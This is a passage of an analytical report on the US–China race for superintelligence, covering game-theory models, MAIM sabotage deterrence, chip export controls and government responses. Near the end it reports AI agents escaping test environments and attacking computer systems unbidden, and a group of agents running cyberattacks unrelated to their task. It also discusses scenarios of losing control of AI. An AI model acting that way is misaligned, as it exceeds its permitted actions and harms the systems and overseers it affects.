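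Advocates of a national project see such theft as a reason to bring the work under government protection. Secrecy would stop distillation, which requires access to the model, but it would not reliably stop spies, who got the plans of the first atomic bomb out of Los Alamos. Katzke and Futerman think that extreme security would also be expensive, deter talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

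Together, these objections make a permanent, world-dominating lead look unlikely unless AI improves extremely fast, stays secret and defeats nuclear deterrence before anyone can respond. But even a small chance of permanent subjugation can frighten a government into racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman instead accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They also assume that states care most about their own survival. They argue that racing would endanger even the leading country in three ways.

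A rival might attack the project. China and Russia rely on their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they would see a project that could remove that ability as a threat to their existence. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, betting that the United States would not respond with nuclear war. Or they might steal enough of the technology to keep up, which would deny the leader a lasting lead. If the spying failed, they would have more reason to attack.

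Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might hide the project, which would be difficult because of the chips, electricity and researchers it would need. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down.

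This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. Any lead long enough for a year of safety work might also be long enough to provoke an attack.

The project might also lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is more likely, and worse, if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that made it. The AI would probably have to improve very fast to gain that advantage before rivals caught up, which would leave little time to test whether old safety methods still worked.

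Finally, a government that kept control of a superintelligence could use it as a weapon at home as well as abroad. The few people in charge of it, whether officials, officers or company executives, would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and everybody else. A secret crash programme would give the public and its representatives little chance to decide who should control the result, even though many advocates want the United States to win in order to protect democracy.

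Katzke and Futerman conclude that superpowers that understood all this would be in an assurance game. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back therefore loses a state 1 point if the other races and gains it 8 if the other also holds back, so it is the better choice whenever the chance that the other will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%. With such payoffs, even inspection that is far from perfect could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

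The 11% threshold depends heavily on the score of 0 for holding back alone. If superintelligence is decisive, a state that holds back alone may end up permanently subject to its rival, which Katzke and Futerman themselves treat as one of the worst outcomes for a state. If that outcome is scored at −40 and nothing else changes, a state has to be about 84% sure that the other side will hold back before it does better by holding back too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that mutual racing also deserves a much lower score, since it could end in war or extinction, and that this lower score would bring the threshold down again. The disagreement is about how much protection a state gains by racing once its rival has started.

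They also explain how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead instead. That would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It builds, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

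The other dangers could also reverse it. If building also carried a 10% chance of a catastrophic war and a 5% chance of tyranny at home, the total risk would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 23%. The United States would then do better to stop, even without an agreement. These percentages are only illustrative, but a government that compared only the danger of its own AI with the danger of a rival's would leave out the risks of war and tyranny.

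### Ways out of the trap

An attack may be unlikely. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Attackers might also fail to stop the programme, and a government seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building atomic or hydrogen bombs, even though the United States was far stronger at the time and its leaders knew what the weapons could do. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of an attack would rise sharply if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The risk would also rise in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

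If the risk of attack is low, a long lead is easier to keep, and Aschenbrenner's plan looks better. But a government with a long lead would still have to choose to use it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI without showing much concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also wonder how the plan would end, since Washington would have to either frighten Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm and overthrow its government, and neither would be easy.

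A government that expects to win the race and doubts it would lose control of its superintelligence can also deny that this is an assurance game. In the payoffs above, racing alone is worth 2 because it is so dangerous. A president who thought that an American superintelligence would be safe, that China would not dare to attack and that American dominance would be good for the world might value racing alone at 12. That is more than the 10 for mutual restraint, so this president is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if inspection showed that China was holding back. Katzke and Futerman exclude such a president by assuming that states seek security and not dominance, but Amodei's "eternal 1991" sounds like more than security.

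Rendall and colleagues question that confidence because at most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might believe they were ahead. Such a mistake wastes money in an ordinary arms race, but in a race for superintelligence it could also lead each side to reject a fair agreement because it expected to win outright.

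Researchers also disagree about inspection. Katzke and Futerman agree that governments could not police AI in general, because armies and businesses use the same systems, but they think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a ban would disrupt little because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They rely partly on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology and when the two are not closely mixed. But in the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe themselves place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

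The way AI has developed favours the gloomier view. Companies train their most advanced models in the largest data centres and then sell them to the public, so an inspector who found a huge training run would still have to decide whether it was for a product or a bid for dominance. Limiting the size of all training runs would avoid that problem but would also restrict the companies. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspection could therefore work for a time, perhaps many years, but not permanently.

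The warning about tyranny should apply to anyone who builds superintelligence quickly and in secret, whether a government or a private company. A company that built it would give its executives the same power with even fewer checks, and Aschenbrenner saw this as a reason for the government to take over.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expected China to notice it and respond. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each great power knows that if it tries to dominate the others with AI, they will sabotage the attempt. A rival could start with covert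 cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They feared that officials in an AI race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the only alternative was to fall behind. Under MAIM, a country that raced would expect to lose its data centres and gain nothing, so even a government that cares only about power has a reason to hold back. MAIM also needs no treaty and very little trust.

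Critics of MAIM responded quickly. In April 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, set out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

One difficulty with MAIM is deciding when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed on what a bid for superintelligence looks like or how far it can go before a rival should strike. A mistake like the missile gap could lead a state to attack a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model.

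Sabotage may also only cause a delay. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its programme. An AI company can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so each would have to consider how the other might retaliate. Mueller notes that a country may be unable to prove who carried out a covert attack against it, which makes it harder to deter such attacks by threatening punishment.

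MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires data centres to stay exposed to attack. Hidden submarines made the nuclear balance more stable, but a country that could protect its data centres could race without fear of attack. Each government therefore has a strong reason to bury, guard and disperse its data centres, and its rival then has a reason to strike before the work is finished. This looks like the nuclear stand-off of the 1950s as Jervis described it.

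The threat of sabotage could still have some value if leaders are unsure how a rival would react. Fear of a violent response may be enough to discourage a country from openly declaring that it intends to dominate the world with AI. It is much less likely to stop private companies from advancing gradually, since no single training run would seem to justify a war.

### Between racing and stopping

Governments have options besides a crash programme or a treaty. Katzke and Futerman note that most American politicians in 2024 wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which need not mean racing to superintelligence. Washington has not followed even that policy consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also doubt that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. If it is not,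 an American crash programme meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

If Fearon is right, a government that fears falling behind can reduce the danger by spending on submarines, secure communications and other protection for its nuclear forces, which would make a rival's superintelligence less likely to be decisive. This spending would address the fear that drives the race, and a rival would have less reason to object to it than to a project aimed at dominance. As Fearon acknowledges, it could still start an arms race if each side responded to the other's precautions with new weapons.

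The political scientist Sarah Kreps, also writing in the Perry World House collection, takes the unusual position that a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can only guess what their rivals have. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the same volume that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Even if Kreps is right, her argument gives little support to a national project, because such a project would be fast but secret.

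Rendall and colleagues want the United States to do more safety research, alone if necessary, and to share what it learns. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A method for keeping AI under control could be worth sharing for the same reason.

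The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI obedient can also make it more useful and therefore more tempting to deploy, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Tests that reveal when an AI is escaping control may be safer to share than techniques meant to prevent it, because a government that runs such a test may find a reason to stop.

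## Is the rival really racing?

Most American arguments for a crash programme assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, or soon will be. Katzke and Futerman point out that in an assurance game, a mistaken belief of this kind can be enough to start a race. Suppose Washington and Beijing would each hold back if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. Washington misreads Beijing, puts the chance at 20% and launches a programme. Beijing sees the programme and starts its own, which makes Washington's initially false belief true.

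### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, by four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities kept Chinese websites from showing the match live. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had been a kind of Sputnik moment for Chinese politicians. The defeat was probably not the only cause of the plan, since the White House had published its own AI strategy in October 2016.

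The 2017 plan in turn made Americans fear losing an AI race with China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Soon afterwards, a sponsored magazine article by a consultancy and a think tank described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race. The same year, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as he sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

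### What China says and what it pays for

China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, is meant to spread AI through the economy, partly to make up for an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Leaders who think of AI this way have little reason to race for it.

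Official Chinese documents are hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths towards what the term describes, which Transformer takes as a sign that Beijing has not committed to AGI. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the term can no longer be read as "general-purpose AI", because the same passage mentions general-purpose models separately. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested but not convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

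Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the whole AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Z.ai (also called Zhipu), one of the Chinese companies most openly interested in AGI, has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its share sale. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has also not gathered the country's scarce AI chips into one project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models.

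This is good evidence against a large programme, but weaker evidence against a secret one. Anyone who relied on Washington's published plans in 1943 would have missed the Manhattan Project. A data-centre project as large as the biggest American ones would be harder to hide.

### China's safety proposals

Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, focused more on preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a small but real change.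 In her view, Chinese officials had treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the gap closed.

The conference also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, it had 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that the organization was a bid to compete with the United States for influence over AI governance.

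A government can propose controls and race at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union both did this in 1946, when each offered a plan for controlling atomic weapons while working on its own weapons. Rules that slow down a country's own companies are better evidence that it is holding back. Schaefer expected China to test models more thoroughly before release and to restrict what its companies could publish. As of July 2026, Lu thought China's requirements for the underlying models were still modest.

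### Who promotes the story of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, warned with a colleague in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In a passage from his later chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

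In the 2026 paper "When the chips are down", Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim treat technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry. The article in Transformer, based largely on that paper, describes how the companies used the story of a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Scale AI, whose chief executive had pressed for more military spending on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

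These companies had a motive to exaggerate, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap, but a motive does not make a claim false. Some companies also profit from the opposite view, such as Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls misguided. And not everyone in Washington had a commercial motive. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the research groups that influenced the policy.) Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a strong case that Americans created most of the story of a race, but whether the story is true depends on what is happening in China.

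### The case that China is racing

Several Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek, the best known, has pursued three routes to it: mathematics and coding, language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls human-level general AI "a key strategic goal" of intense research in China and the United States. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as a machine that can act in the physical and social world, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo.

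This exposes a weakness in the claim that American companies are racing and China is not. The claim compares companies with a government. A fairer comparison is between the two countries' companies, and the Chinese ones differ from the American ones less in ambition than in money and chips. They also have more varied ideas about how to reach AGI. Many leading Chinese scientists think AGI will have to learn by acting in the physical world through robots, which would take longer than the American plan of having AI write the code for better AI.

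But Qian warns against relying on what Chinese researchers call their work. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that fed its own experience back into its training and discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian thinks both were in effect attempting recursive self-improvement, but neither used that term, and the laboratory called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". Automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so a country could come close to superintelligence without its leaders deciding to race.

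China's armed forces are also adopting AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that war was becoming "intelligentised", and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the military had built an intelligence tool from one of Meta's freely available models. This shows that the military wants to keep up, as the American one does, but a tool built from a rival's published model is poor evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

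Smuggling shows how badly Chinese buyers want advanced chips, but it is weak evidence that China is racing, because a company that only wanted to sell chatbots or run factories would want the same chips. A column reprinted in Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* describes Southeast Asia as a critical route for smuggling them into China. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025.

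The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) considers the question settled and describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate from April 2025 between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to build AGI, favoured the sceptic. The believer's best evidence was the excitement over DeepSeek, which had brought high-level meetings and new money, but the money was going mostly into applications. Xi has spoken in general terms of a mobilisation like the one that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite, but by then he had not ordered one for AGI. The evidence up to late 2026 still best supports the sceptic's view of the government, though the companies' work makes that view less reassuring than it was.

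### Scharre's test

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, asked the narrower question of whether there was an AI *arms* race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Two or more countries are in an arms race if they have roughly comparable power, closely connected foreign and defence policies, and military spending that grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Military spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10% a year and sometimes reaches 25%.

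Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about power and policy but clearly did not meet the one about spending. The Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that in a single year would have raised total military spending by less than 1%. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still only about 1%, and that the real contest was over which armed forces could adopt AI successfully.

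The result depends on which spending one counts. The Pentagon's requests for AI money grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. That would easily pass Wallace's threshold if it applied to a single technology, but Wallace meant the whole military budget. His test would also miss a race to superintelligence paid for by private companies. Scharre noted that most private spending on AI does not go into weapons, which is a good reason not to call the contest an arms race, but some of those involved may still be hurrying because they fear a rival.

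He preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, and he worried that belief in a race would lead armed forces to use AI before they had tested it. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme cut its testing without pressure from a foreign rival, so a perceived race would add to a problem that armed forces already have.

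### How chip controls looked from each side

Training advanced AI requires many specialised chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build the machines needed to make the best of them. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making them.

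The administration said it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, later called the measures "tailored" and denied that they were a technology blockade. But three weeks before they came out, he had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Both descriptions are partly right. The same chips can train medical and military models, so Washington could not block the military use without also blocking the medical one. In Jervis's terms, the defensive measure was indistinguishable from an offensive one.

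China answered in 2023 by barring operators of important infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron and requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. That gave Washington evidence that China would use its own supplies against the United States. In October the United States extended its controls to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This showed Beijing that complying with one set of limits would not protect it from the next. In May 2024 China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry. The United States tightened its controls again that December, and the next day China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

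DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 showed that Chinese companies could build impressive AI despite the controls. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, said the release proved that the race was close and that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's rules on AI. China told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report listed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

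Loosening the controls did not ease tensions either. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, a weakened model made for China. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave China another reason to stop depending on it. China then summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in its chips, which the company denied. The Australian university UTS (2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency as a result. By May 2026 Washington had also authorised sales of the more powerful H200, which Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets as another signal of power.

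Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addressed this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closed an obvious gap for Washington, but from Beijing it looks as though the restrictions now follow Chinese companies abroad. China has meanwhile considered restricting exports of its own most advanced models, as Asia Society noted in July. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

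The security dilemma does not explain everything here. China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022, and American officials openly wanted a lead as well as safety. There is also a serious defence of the controls on grounds of caution. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Dario Amodei's argument of September 2026 that a Chinese lead would put democracies in grave danger. Amodei concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On that view, controls that lengthen the lead leave more time for safety. Bauschard replies that China could see a very large American lead as a reason to act while it still can.

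So far the controls do not seem to have driven Beijing into a crash programme for AGI. Qian suggests that the shortage of chips may even have encouraged Chinese researchers to favour routes to AGI that need less computing power. The damage to trust is clearer. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan and declared a race for global dominance in its first line. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

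### Signs that would settle it

| Sign | A racing China | A China that is only competing | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state pools them for one or two huge training projects | Many companies use them for many purposes | No pooling in public view |
| Money | Goes to the most advanced models, whatever the losses | Goes to products, robots and factories | Mostly the second |
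| Openness | The best models and researchers drop out of sight | Companies publish models to win users | Many models still open, but export limits under discussion |
| Official goals | Leaders set a date for AGI and put someone in charge | Leaders tell researchers to explore it | "Explore" |
| Safety rules | Favoured laboratories get exemptions | Rules apply to everyone and tighten | Rules modest, tightening expected |

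The first sign is the most useful, because a state short of chips could hardly race without pooling them. Official goals are the least reliable, for the reasons Qian gives. Secrecy is ambiguous. In 1942 Flerov correctly inferred an American bomb project from the absence of fission papers in physics journals, but Beijing might restrict its best models because it fears misuse or wants to stop foreigners copying them.

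Advocates of racing reply that proof that a rival is racing would come too late. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes their reasoning that if the first to build AGI wins everything, each side will deploy an unsafe system to stop the other from going first. Frisch and Peierls reasoned similarly about Germany in 1940. Unlike Britain then, the United States has a lead, and how long it can wait depends on how quickly it would notice a Chinese effort. If a Chinese crash programme needed 18 months to catch up and outsiders would spot it within 6, Washington would have a year to respond. If China could secretly pool chips it already owned and copy American methods, Washington might have no time. Spending more on watching Chinese data centres would therefore reduce the pressure to race, and it would give Beijing little new to fear, unlike an American crash programme.

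A Chinese analyst could use the same table to study the United States. Leading American companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, and OpenAI hopes to have AI building its own successors by 2028. These companies spend far more than their Chinese rivals, and the government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. The government has not pooled the chips, but American companies have so many that it would hardly need to. The analyst would have better evidence of an American race than Americans have of a Chinese one, and could just as easily conclude that waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

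## What have governments done when alarm about AI rose?

Alarm about AI has risen sharply three times since ChatGPT appeared: in 2023, January 2025 and autumn 2026. People mainly feared the technology itself in 2023 and 2026, but in 2025 they feared a Chinese company. The three episodes are a rough test of whether alarm speeds up a race, if we separate what governments said from what they required.

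### 2023: fear of the technology

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed too. The statement did not mention China or who should build AI first.

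Governments responded within months. In November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute.

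Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model then in use was known to have been trained with that much computation. Neither the order nor the declaration limited what anyone could build.

Some government action did speed up. Sunak's government put £225 million into a new AI supercomputer, and Biden had tightened the chip controls on China two weeks before his executive order. But no government began a crash programme, so the 2023 alarm does not fit the idea that leaders will hurry to build a technology when they hear it is dangerous. The alarm did not slow anyone down either, and the companies whose heads had signed the statement went on training larger models.

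Much of this response did not last. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and President Trump repealed it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. At the summit in Paris the next month, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, and Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Both safety institutes survived, but their governments took the word "safety" out of their names. California's legislature put its rules in a law, which is harder to cancel than an executive order. The law, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

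### January 2025: fear of a rival

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office in January 2025. The model was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on computing power for the final training run of the model R1 was built on. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

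Like Sputnik, R1 proved less than many people assumed. It showed that a Chinese company could build an excellent model, but not that China had overtaken the United States or that its government was racing. The $6 million figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying chips. Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in prices, and that one of Anthropic's models had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. One reader in the forum discussion *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls* objected that Amodei had ignored R1-Zero, a related model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which the reader considered DeepSeek's most important result.

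American policy turned towards winning the race at about the same time, but DeepSeek's release did not cause the turn. Trump revoked Biden's order a week before the stock market panic. The next day he and Altman announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Two days after that, he ordered his officials to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. DeepSeek's release gave the administration a popular argument for a policy it had already chosen. Sacks, for example, cited R1 to defend scrapping Biden's rules.

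The scare had clearer effects elsewhere. Altman welcomed the new competitor and promised to move up some of OpenAI's releases. Several governments barred officials from using DeepSeek's app, and members of Congress proposed doing the same. In Paris, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, though it was also worried about Europe's weak economy. That November, it proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act.

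The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of whether advanced models threatened national security, so some of the concerns of 2023 remained. But the only restraints prompted by the alarm over DeepSeek were limits on using the rival's products or supplying it.

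### Autumn 2026: the companies ask to slow down

By the summer of 2026 the evidence of danger was more concrete. AI agents at several companies had escaped from test environments and attacked computer systems without being asked to. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to develop ways to control the pace of AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and warned the public.

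On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents had worked together on cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

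He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models showed the problems researchers needed to solve.

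His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
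3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with means of checking that everyone complied.

Amodei's condition was that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China, and he did not propose to stop training models. Bauschard quotes his warning that Chinese projects would run the risks American companies were trying to avoid and that, even if the Chinese projects avoided disaster, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

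This condition leaves little time. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Giving up the whole lead would therefore gain them a year at best, and he wanted one or two. The rest would have to come from lengthening the lead or reaching an agreement with China. He asked for both, although lengthening the lead makes an agreement harder. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei used his September essay to urge Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

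Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk and Hassabis also agreed, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated support. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of their companies, dismissed the risks as overblown. It is rare for so many competitors to ask for their own industry to slow down, and their doing so suggests that at least some of them saw the race as an assurance game.

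### What Washington and Beijing replied

Trump rejected the idea within two days. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes him saying that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but said the people asking for them were raising things that would not happen. On 14 September he telephoned a conference where Huang was speaking and called the industry's warnings "a hoax". Trump believed in the technology's power but denied the danger of losing control of it, so that danger was not his reason for hurrying.

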